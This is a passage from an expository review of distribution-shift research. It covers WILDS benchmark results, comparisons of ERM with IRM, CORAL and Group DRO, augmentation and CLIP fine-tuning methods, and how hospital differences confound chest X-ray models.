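Part of the Amazon gap is due to chance. Each reviewer has 75 test reviews, so even if the model had the same 71.9% chance of being right on every review, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would be only 65.4%. The actual figure is 53.8%. Little of the remaining difference comes from the reviewers being new, because 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3% even for reviewers who also appear in the training data. The difference is mostly because the model predicts ratings more accurately for some reviewers than for others, and some people may write reviews that give little hint of the rating.

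FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, combines a shift in time with a shift in region. A model trained on images from before 2013 was 69.1% accurate on African images from the same years, higher than for Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was 32.3% for Africa and between 55% and 59% for every other region. Comparing regions within the earlier period would not have revealed this problem, and average accuracy across all regions fell by 6.7 points between the two periods. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over those years. African images also show a different mix of buildings, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere.

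On PovertyMap, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell only from 0.82 to 0.78 when the model was tested on all villages in new countries. But much of that correlation comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. Among rural villages alone, it was 0.46, compared with 0.60 for a model trained on data from every country.

These drops are for standard models under the benchmark's rules, and a team free to use any available method or data might see much smaller ones. The best entrants in an earlier competition on the RxRx1 data reached almost perfect accuracy on new batches, where the WILDS baseline scores 29.9%. They used larger networks and richer images, combined several predictions, and exploited the fixed layout of the experiments. They also had labels for some control samples in the test batches. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues left out a widely available animal detector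 that usually improves results, because its training data is not public and they wanted controlled comparisons. The WILDS scores are therefore better for comparing training methods than for estimating how a finished system would perform.

### Shifts that did not get in

Every row of the results table has a drop partly because WILDS only included datasets that had one. The results therefore show that natural shifts can hurt performance, but not how often they do. According to the Stanford AI Lab's post announcing the benchmark, the team also looked at datasets in autonomous driving, policing and computational biology, and either saw no substantial drop or traced the differences to other causes.

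The selection also affects how much training methods appear to improve on ERM. A method has little to gain over ERM on a shift that barely lowers ERM's performance. Gains measured on WILDS are therefore probably larger than the same methods would achieve on a typical new camera or user, where ERM's performance may not drop at all.

Koh and colleagues rejected several shifts in product and business reviews. They trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews up to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. It was at most 1.1 points less accurate than a model trained on the later years. On Yelp business reviews, the largest drop in accuracy over time was 3.1 points.

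The loss from shifts between product categories varied. A model trained on four categories, including books and electronics, scored 75.4% on those four and 75.2% on clothing, shoes and jewellery, so a train-to-train comparison would have shown almost no drop. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the same category, which puts the loss at almost 8 points. The train-to-train comparison hides this loss because clothing reviews are easier to classify, the reverse of the wheat case. In most other categories the loss was small or absent, although some of the comparison models had less training data, so Koh and colleagues do not rule out larger losses.

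The choice to include Amazon in WILDS but not Yelp was partly a matter of judgement. On Yelp, accuracy was 71.5% on average and 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, a gap of 15.5 points, close to Amazon's 18.1. But each Yelp reviewer had only 25 test reviews, so chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. The actual figure was about 4 points lower than chance would produce, compared with about 12 points on Amazon.

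For driving, Koh and colleagues used BDD100K, a large set of images taken from cars, and asked a model which of nine kinds of object appeared in each. Accuracy was 87.1% on a mix of day and night images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. It fell by one point when the model moved from New York to California. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides of a talk on WILDS, David, Kundaje and colleagues attribute the lack of a drop in the day–night test to the diversity of the training images, about half of which were not taken in daytime. The task also matters, since other researchers had found that models do worse at night on the same data when they have to outline objects or locate them precisely, whereas a car's tail lights may be enough to recognise that it is present.

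In the New York stop-and-frisk data, the model's precision differed widely by race, but the shift did not cause the disparities. The task was to predict, from what a police officer could observe beforehand, whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy as racially discriminatory, used the records only to study the statistics. At a threshold where the model found 60% of all weapons, its precision, the share of flagged people who were armed, was 36.2% for white pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians.

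A lack of data on Black pedestrians does not seem to have caused this. Training only on them, with a training set of the same size, gave a precision of 13.1% for Black pedestrians, no better than before. The same test for the Bronx, the borough where the model did worst, gave 7.4%, compared with 7.5% before. Black and Hispanic people also made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues conclude that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and changing how much weight each group gets in training cannot fix that.

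A performance drop was not enough for a dataset to be included in WILDS. One excluded dataset required a model to predict where two proteins, MAX and JUND, bind to DNA in cell types absent from training. For MAX, average precision was 68.3 on the training cell types and 45.0 on liver. A model trained on liver data reached only 57.6, so about half of the drop came from liver being harder. For JUND, models trained on a single cell type did better than models trained on several, even when each was tested on cell types it had trained on. This suggested that the network or its inputs could not capture all the variation between cells, which a different training method was unlikely to fix. Training was also unstable. For MAX on liver, runs that did better on the validation cell type tended to do worse on the test one, which would have made it almost impossible to choose a model sensibly.

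For other shifts there was no suitable data. Commercial speech recognition makes more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, but the companies' training data is not public, and the open datasets lack either enough speaker diversity or enough natural speech. Medical records were difficult because, as David and colleagues note, label definitions and clinical procedures often change over time and between hospitals. The same patient record may then need a different label, which a model cannot learn from the old data.

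## Did methods designed for confounded data improve results on WILDS?

The drops described so far are for models trained with ERM. Koh and colleagues also trained models with IRM, CORAL and Group DRO on the WILDS datasets. IRM and Group DRO had become known for their gains on benchmarks with planted cues. IRM beat ERM by 50 points on Colored MNIST, and Group DRO raised minority-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60% to 83%. If such gains carry over to natural shifts, these methods should also beat ERM on WILDS.

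### The same conditions for every method

Koh and colleagues used the same standard network for every method on a given dataset, such as a ResNet or DenseNet for images and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for text. They chose the stopping point and the hyperparameters, including the strength of the IRM and CORAL penalties, based on the score on the OOD validation set. They trained each model at least three times. The table gives the average OOD score in the same metrics as before, and its last column gives the range across methods of the standard deviation between runs.

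| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 6.4 to 8.1 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
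| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

On the nine datasets with new test domains (all but CivilComments), ERM scored higher than the other method in 24 of 25 comparisons. The exception was CORAL on iWildCam, which scored 1.8 points higher than ERM. That lead is not much larger than ERM's own variation between runs, and it did not reappear when the WILDS team later gave CORAL many extra unlabelled photographs.

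Many of the losses are small. On Amazon no method was more than 1.4 points behind ERM, and on Camelyon17 the scores vary so much between runs that the order of the methods means little. IRM's losses were much larger on iWildCam's camera-trap photos, where it scored less than half of ERM's macro F1, and on RxRx1's cell images, where it reached little more than a quarter of ERM's accuracy. It was the worst of the four methods on six of the eight datasets with new domains where Koh and colleagues tried it. IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST therefore did not predict even the direction of its effect on WILDS.

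Part of this loss may come from the tuning. With a penalty weight close to zero, IRM is almost the same as ERM, so a search that included very small weights should have found a model about as good as ERM's. It didn't, which suggests either that the search stopped at larger weights or that the validation data was a poor guide to the test data. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, which examined iWildCam and FMoW, reports a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam. But a better search of this kind would only have brought IRM level with ERM, far short of a 50-point gain.

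### CivilComments, where the methods did help

On CivilComments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, and CORAL and IRM each raised it by about ten points. Koh and colleagues attribute the CORAL and IRM gains to upsampling rather than to the methods' penalties. Their implementation of both methods showed the network examples from the minority group more often.

Group DRO's gain may also come largely from class balancing. Balanced sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments alone raised ERM to 69.2%, leaving Group DRO 0.8 points ahead, well within the variation between runs. A year later, the WILDS team used class-balanced ERM as the baseline on this dataset, and the other methods performed about as well.

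CivilComments is the WILDS dataset most like Waterbirds. All its groups occur in training, some are rare, a known cue (the mention of an identity) may mislead the classifier, and the metric is worst-group accuracy. Methods therefore seem to carry over to a natural shift when it has the structure that researchers built into Waterbirds. But this is only one dataset, and what carried over may be quite narrow, because giving rare examples more weight helps whenever the worst group is rare, whether or not a spurious cue is involved.

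Group DRO does not necessarily beat ERM when a benchmark scores models on the groups where they do badly. It did slightly worse than ERM on FMoW and Amazon, which both use such scores. In FMoW, accuracy for Africa dropped on the later images, and reweighting the earlier training images would not add any later ones. In Amazon, the test reviewers are new, and the groups where models do badly are not a small set under-represented in the training data.

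### Was the comparison fair to the newer methods?

Koh and colleagues point out that researchers designed most of these methods for other settings, such as domain adaptation for CORAL and subpopulation shift for Group DRO. This is a reasonable defence of CORAL and Group DRO, but not of IRM, which was designed for domain generalisation and did worst. Koh and colleagues were optimistic about future methods because WILDS offers many more training domains than earlier benchmarks, along with metadata about them.

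*Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training hyperparameters improved the ERM baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW, so the baseline was not unusually strong either. A method that beats the ERM column above by two or three points may owe its lead to better tuning.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found this problem in domain generalisation. They ran ERM and eight alternatives, including IRM, CORAL and Group DRO, on the seven image datasets of DomainBed. These include Colored MNIST, rotated digits, photographs from camera traps, and collections that mix photographs with cartoons or sketches. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

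"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with other methods on the seven DomainBed datasets. When settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy. CORAL had the highest average, 67.2%, while IRM had 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. The paper also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three. It does not claim that no method could.

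Their ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, which mixes photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. They suspect the improvement came from strong data augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than many earlier papers had used. Some of the gains reported in those papers were therefore probably gains over a weak version of ERM.

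In DomainBed, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST depended on which data were used to choose the settings. IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when the settings were chosen with data from the test domain, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they were chosen with data from the training domains. These scores average over all three domains, so they are not comparable with the original ones, which cover only the reversed domain. Someone moving a model to a new hospital rarely has labelled data from it for tuning, so Colored MNIST would have shown them no gain from IRM.

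Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked for the conditions under which IRM beats ERM. They gradually increased the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, starting from zero. With few or no flipped labels, ERM did about as well as IRM and V-REx, a related method that penalises differences in loss between domains. As the share grew, IRM and V-REx did better than ERM. A large network trained with ERM eventually memorises the wrong labels, and the penalties in IRM and V-REx interfere with that. The standard dataset therefore favours IRM largely because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped 25% of its labels.

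Qiao and Low then added wrong labels to other datasets, and the advantage mostly disappeared. On Waterbirds with 10% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for ERM, 58.8% for IRM and 59.2% for V-REx. V-REx led by 4.5 points on one version of the celebrity faces dataset. On four sets of images from different sources, including the camera traps in DomainBed, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM, even though Qiao and Low chose models using data from the test distribution. Waterbirds is also manually confounded, so the advantage did not carry over even from one manually confounded benchmark to another.

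### Adding unlabelled data

WILDS scores have nonetheless risen considerably since 2021. The WILDS team tried adding unlabelled data, which is usually much cheaper to collect. Hospitals accumulate slides in their normal work, for instance, but a pathologist has to mark the tumours by hand. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2022) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. It kept the labelled data and the metrics the same, so earlier results remain comparable.

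The tested methods fall into three families. CORAL and DANN train the network to produce similar features for labelled and unlabelled data. DANN does this by training the features so that a second network can't tell the domains apart. Self-training methods let a model label the unlabelled examples and then train on those labels. Self-supervised methods first train the network on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words, and then fine-tune it on the labelled data.

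Most methods did not beat ERM. The clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW, where Noisy Student, a form of self-training, and SwAV, a form of self-supervision, consistently raised OOD scores. CORAL, DANN and two other self-training methods did worse than ERM on the same two datasets. Every method did worse than ERM on the wheat, molecule and poverty datasets, and about as well as ERM on the two text datasets.

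The most surprising result was on iWildCam, where no method improved when given unlabeled photographs from 3,215 more cameras. ERM did much better when it had the true labels for those photographs, so the photographs contained useful information that the methods failed to extract.

To check their implementations, Sagawa and colleagues also ran the methods on DomainNet, training models to classify photographs and testing them on sketches. All the methods except CORAL beat ERM there. DomainNet has no planted cue, but its shift is still artificial, and success on it was a poor predictor of success on most of WILDS.

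On Camelyon17, much of the improvement needed no unlabelled data. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM with standard data augmentation (randomly rotating the training images, changing their colours or masking a patch), which raised accuracy on the fifth hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%.

### Augmentations aimed at a known difference

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, took this further by using knowledge of each dataset to choose the alterations. They distinguish two kinds of feature that vary between domains. Some are spurious, such as the exact arrangement of trees in front of one camera. Others help to predict the label in any domain, such as the type of habitat, since a camera in a Guatemalan forest will not photograph a wild African elephant. A targeted augmentation randomises the spurious features and preserves the useful ones.

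One augmentation for iWildCam cuts the animal out of a photograph and pastes it onto a background from another camera, using only cameras that also photographed that species so that the habitat stays roughly right. Another, for Camelyon17, varies the colours of the two stains that pathologists apply to tissue, a technique from earlier pathology research.

On iWildCam, the targeted augmentation reached a macro F1 of 36.5, compared with 30.2 for plain training and 33.3 for the best of the other methods Gao and colleagues tried. On Camelyon17 it reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the others. Methods that try to make the network ignore everything that differs between domains, including IRM, CORAL and DANN, mostly did worse than plain training. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, regardless of habitat, the macro F1 on iWildCam was 34.7, so about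 a quarter of the gain over plain training depended on preserving the habitat.

Their analysis of a simple linear model helps explain why targeted augmentation works. A model trained on few domains can't separate the spurious domain-specific features from the useful ones, and more examples from the same domains don't help. Plain training needs roughly as many domains as there are domain-specific features. Targeted augmentation removes the spurious ones, so the number of domains it needs depends only on the useful ones. Beyond that number, its excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$, where $D$ is the number of training domains. In their simulations, 500 of the domain-specific features were spurious and five were useful. This may be why the gain was much larger on Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, than on iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras.

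Targeted augmentation, like a manually confounded benchmark, requires a person to name the misleading cue in advance. IRM is designed to find the cue by comparing domains. On WILDS, having a pathologist identify the stain as the misleading cue worked better than IRM.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, tried to do without the expert. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Phase carries most of the shapes in an image, and amplitude carries much of its colour and texture. Wang and colleagues keep the phase of a labelled training image $x_1$ and mix part of its amplitude $\mathcal{A}$ with that of another image $x_2$, which may be an unlabelled one from the target domain:

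$$\mathcal{A}(\hat{x}) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{A}(x_1) + \lambda\,\mathcal{A}(x_2)$$

The method then blends the result with a direct mixture of the two images. This scored 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 36.3 on iWildCam. Before mixing, the method pretrains the network on unlabelled images, including some from the target domain. On Camelyon17, this pretraining and a careful fine-tuning procedure gave 91.4% without mixing, so they account for most of the improvement over plain ERM. On iWildCam, the same procedure without mixing gave 31.2, about the same as plain ERM, so the whole gain came from mixing. These are also domain adaptation scores, because the method trains on images from the test domain. The stain-colour method reached its 90.5% without such images.

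### Large pretrained models

The largest gains have come from starting with a better network. Gao and colleagues used ordinary ERM to fine-tune ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and text from the internet. It scored 43.5 on iWildCam and 96.0% on Camelyon17, which is 12.5 and 25.7 points above the 2021 ERM baselines. Adding the targeted augmentations raised the scores by a further 2.0 points on iWildCam and 1.1 on Camelyon17.

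The table lists these scores with the earlier ones. The networks and available training data differ between rows, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable.

| Training method | Starting network | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Standard | 31.0 | 70.3% | Koh and colleagues |
| Targeted augmentation | Standard | 36.5 | 90.5% | Gao and colleagues |
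| Frequency and pixel mixing, with unlabelled target images | Standard | 36.3 | 96.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| ERM | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.5 | 96.0% | Gao and colleagues |
| Targeted augmentation | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.5 | 97.1% | Gao and colleagues |

CLIP nearly closed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, where the fine-tuned model scored 99.5% on the training hospitals. On iWildCam it raised both scores, but a 12-point gap remained. These results are not evidence of robustness to entirely unfamiliar data, because CLIP's training images came from across the internet and may well include tissue slides and camera-trap photographs. If so, the test domains were less new to CLIP than to a network trained on images from only three hospitals.

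Recent work on WILDS mostly compares ways of adapting such models. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) makes small adjustments to CLIP for each new domain, using a few example images from it. With the smaller ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, it scored 39.2 on iWildCam, against 35.2 for ERM fine-tuning of the same network. This four-point gain is smaller than the difference of about eight points between ERM on the two sizes of CLIP. On FMoW, it reached a worst-region accuracy of 46.5%, compared with 32.3% for ERM in 2021. Another method, DA-MergeLoRA, scored higher than *Proposal2Adapter* on FMoW.

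*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that its method had the highest OOD score on iWildCam among the fine-tuning methods it compares, all on ViT-B/16. On FMoW, the method did no better than a simple L2 penalty. CLIP did badly on both datasets without fine-tuning, so its pretraining helps as a starting point but does not replace labelled data.

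It is hard to say exactly which method leads now, partly because researchers do not all run the same test. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), which also fine-tunes CLIP, reports accuracy on iWildCam instead of the macro F1 that WILDS uses, and it describes an FMoW test set of 17 held-out countries, whereas WILDS holds out later years. Other papers deliberately depart from the rules. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the Camelyon17 hospitals but starts from Phikon, a network pretrained on pathology images, and says its results are not meant as a standard leaderboard submission.

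Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a third-party leaderboard whose entries date from 2022 and 2023, gives a rough ranking. FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same image-text matching that OpenAI used to pretrain it, is first with 46.0. Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, follows with 43.3, and ERM on a large vision transformer has 41.4. The best entry that builds on CORAL has 34.6, compared with 33.3 for a rerun of ERM.

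None of the techniques behind the large gains became known through results on manually confounded benchmarks. Noisy Student and SwAV came from work on ImageNet, the stain augmentation from pathology, and CLIP from large-scale training on internet data. Among methods that are known for results on such benchmarks, Group DRO still has the clearest gain, on CivilComments, and balanced sampling nearly matches it.

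Training with the original ERM settings still gives similar results on Camelyon17. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) used those settings to train a network from scratch on the three training hospitals. The network scored 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two hospitals it had not seen.

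## What happens when medical models move to a new hospital or scanner?

A classifier's accuracy at a new hospital depends on which hospital it is, and on Camelyon17 it also depends heavily on the random seed used in training. Across ten ERM runs by Koh and colleagues that differed only in the seed, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.4 points on the fifth hospital and 3.1 points on the fourth, which they had used to choose the settings. Some models did well on both the training hospitals and the fifth, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them.

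### Noise in the Camelyon17 results

| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | Standard deviation on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% | 6.4 |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% | 7.7 |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% | 8.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% | 7.3 |

All three alternatives scored slightly higher than ERM on the fourth hospital and lower on the fifth. Someone who compared the methods only on the fourth would have picked CORAL or IRM, which scored 6 to 11 points below ERM on the fifth.

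With ten runs per method and a standard deviation of about 7 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 3 points. CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is therefore probably real, IRM's 6.1 is borderline, and Group DRO's 1.9 could easily be chance. Koh and colleagues ask for three runs on other datasets but ten on this one, because three would give a standard error of almost 6 points. Even with ten runs, a team can usually detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and it would need about 190 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.

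CORAL and IRM might also have done better with a weaker penalty, because for each method, tuning selected the weakest penalty tried.

The evidence for the drop itself is stronger. Moving a single slide from the fifth hospital into the training set raised accuracy by 12 points, while none of the three special methods improved it. That slide held only about 6% of the hospital's patches, or roughly 5,000, which made up less than 2% of the training data alongside some 300,000 patches from the training hospitals. Koh and colleagues think a model could do even better with more slides from the fifth hospital, so the shift probably lowers accuracy by more than 12 points.

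WILDS keeps two leaderboards for this dataset because staining is the main source of variation and colour augmentation closes much of the gap. One leaderboard bars colour augmentation and pretrained networks, and the other allows both.

Koh and colleagues also sampled the patches so that half contain tumour at every hospital, which means recognising a hospital by its stain does not help a model predict tumour. In most medical data, the share of sick patients differs between hospitals too, so the hospital becomes a cue for the disease.

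### How a hospital becomes a cue

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied how well a model works at new hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. They trained a DenseNet on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external testing.

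The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
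| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| No training, hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test data, but within each hospital it was no better than the model trained on that hospital alone. The high pooled score comes largely from comparing patients across hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the pooled test set come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia come from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore has an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86.

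Pooling did not clearly harm performance at Indiana. The pooled model's AUC there was 0.815, far below 0.931 but higher than that of either single-hospital model. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) and the ranking of the three models is uncertain.

Zech and colleagues then built what amounts to a manually confounded benchmark from the same X-rays. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

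| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the gap between the rates grew, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell at Indiana, although the intervals for Indiana are again wide.

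In the original data, pneumonia was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, a difference between the 9-fold and 99-fold imbalances that the team planted. The experiments with planted imbalances correctly predicted that pooled scores would be inflated in the natural data. They also suggested that performance would drop at Indiana, but the natural data showed no such drop, perhaps because the natural training set was several times larger.

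A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and 95.6% of Indiana X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

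The same problem can occur inside one hospital. A network identified without error whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was higher partly because most of its X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling software also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the labelling elsewhere. A model that learns to predict more pneumonia at Mount Sinai has therefore partly learned how that hospital's labels were made.

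### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested how often pooling training data from two hospitals does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray8 from NIH and PadChest from Alicante in Spain. For each of nine yes-or-no labels, they trained one DenseNet on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested both models on data from both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy over four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

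Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test set also included data from that hospital. With the total amount of training data held constant, the share rose to 51%.

If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that uses the hospital as a cue should improve on sick patients from A and healthy patients from B, and get worse on healthy patients from A and sick patients from B. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases.

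Part of the loss may occur because adding many healthy patients to the training data makes a model predict disease less often. The loss was usually larger when the second hospital had less disease. Worst-group accuracy was very low even before the addition, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, probably because the models missed most of the rare positive cases. Lowering the threshold for predicting disease might recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the model.

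A network could distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert X-rays from those in the other two collections with 99.6% accuracy, using only an 8 × 8 pixel crop from the centre of each image. It could identify the exact collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease also learned features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

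Balancing the data, which worked nearly as well as Group DRO on CivilComments, was less reliable here. Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients until both hospitals had the same disease rate. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced data 45 times but beat training on one hospital alone just 33 times. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made performance worse 26 times, probably because it discarded useful data.

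### Planted and natural shifts in the same clinical data

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of planted and natural shifts. It tests ERM and seven alternatives on two clinical datasets, first as collected and then with planted cues. The alternatives include Group DRO, IRM, CORAL, V-REx and IGA, which aligns the training gradients of different domains.

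One dataset, eICU, covers 30,680 intensive-care patients, and the task is to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient will die in hospital. The team trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States and tested on the South. The other dataset combines the four X-ray collections that Compton and colleagues later used. For this one, the team trained on Boston and Stanford, validated on NIH and tested on Alicante. They searched ten settings per method and repeated the search five times. They also trained a model on the test site's own data for reference.

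They planted three kinds of cue:

- **A corrupted copy of the label.** They gave the eICU model an extra input that was the true outcome, flipped for some patients. In the strongest version it was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South.
- **Noise tied to the label.** They shifted each eICU patient's recorded admission weight up or down according to the outcome, and reversed the direction in the South.
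- **Biased sampling by gender.** They dropped patients until gender predicted the label. In the eICU training regions, 60% to 80% of the remaining men died, compared with 5% to 15% of the women, while in the South 10% of men and 50% of women died. In the X-rays, pneumonia was more common among men in Boston and Stanford and equally common in both sexes in Alicante.

The table shows test-site AUC for five of the eight methods, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training sites. The models in the gender rows did not receive the patient's gender as an input.

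| Data and shift | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL | IGA | Trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, natural | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.852 |
| eICU, label copy, 10% wrong on average | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.347 | 0.359 | 0.400 | 0.963 |
| eICU, label copy, 30% wrong on average | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.704 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.963 |
| eICU, gender | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.886 |
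| X-rays, eight findings, natural | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.894 |
| X-rays, pneumonia, natural | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.639 | 0.841 |
| X-rays, pneumonia, gender | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.605 | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.840 |

On the natural eICU data, a model trained with ERM on other regions did as well in the South as a model trained there. This left no performance gap for methods such as IRM to close, and strengthening their penalties only lowered the score.

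The natural X-ray shift reduced accuracy. ERM scored 3 points lower than the model trained in Alicante when predicting all eight findings, and 12 points lower on pneumonia. No other method consistently beat ERM. CORAL did best on pneumonia, scoring 3.8 points higher than ERM, but ERM's score varied by about 5 points between repeats.

The methods gained most where the planted cue was strongest. With the copied label wrong for 10% of patients, IGA was almost 10 points ahead of ERM but still did worse than guessing. ERM scored 0.879 on the same patients when it wasn't given the copied label, so all eight methods relied heavily on that label.

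The choice of validation data made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues also chose settings on a separate validation domain of patients whose hospitals had no recorded region. In that domain, the copied label was wrong half the time and so carried no information. Choosing settings this way raised ERM's AUC from 0.305 to 0.678, a gain of 37 points. No method's lead over ERM under the same selection rule was nearly as large.

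IGA's results show that planted cues could be a misleading guide to performance on natural shifts. Across seven versions of the label and noise cues and two ways of choosing settings, IGA had the highest score in six of the 14 comparisons, more than any other method, though some of its leads were within the variation between repeats. On the natural X-ray shift, it was 5 to 8 points behind ERM. The type of data may also explain the difference, because the label and noise cues were only in the eICU data. On X-rays with the planted gender cue and settings chosen on the training sites, IGA was again the worst of the eight methods.

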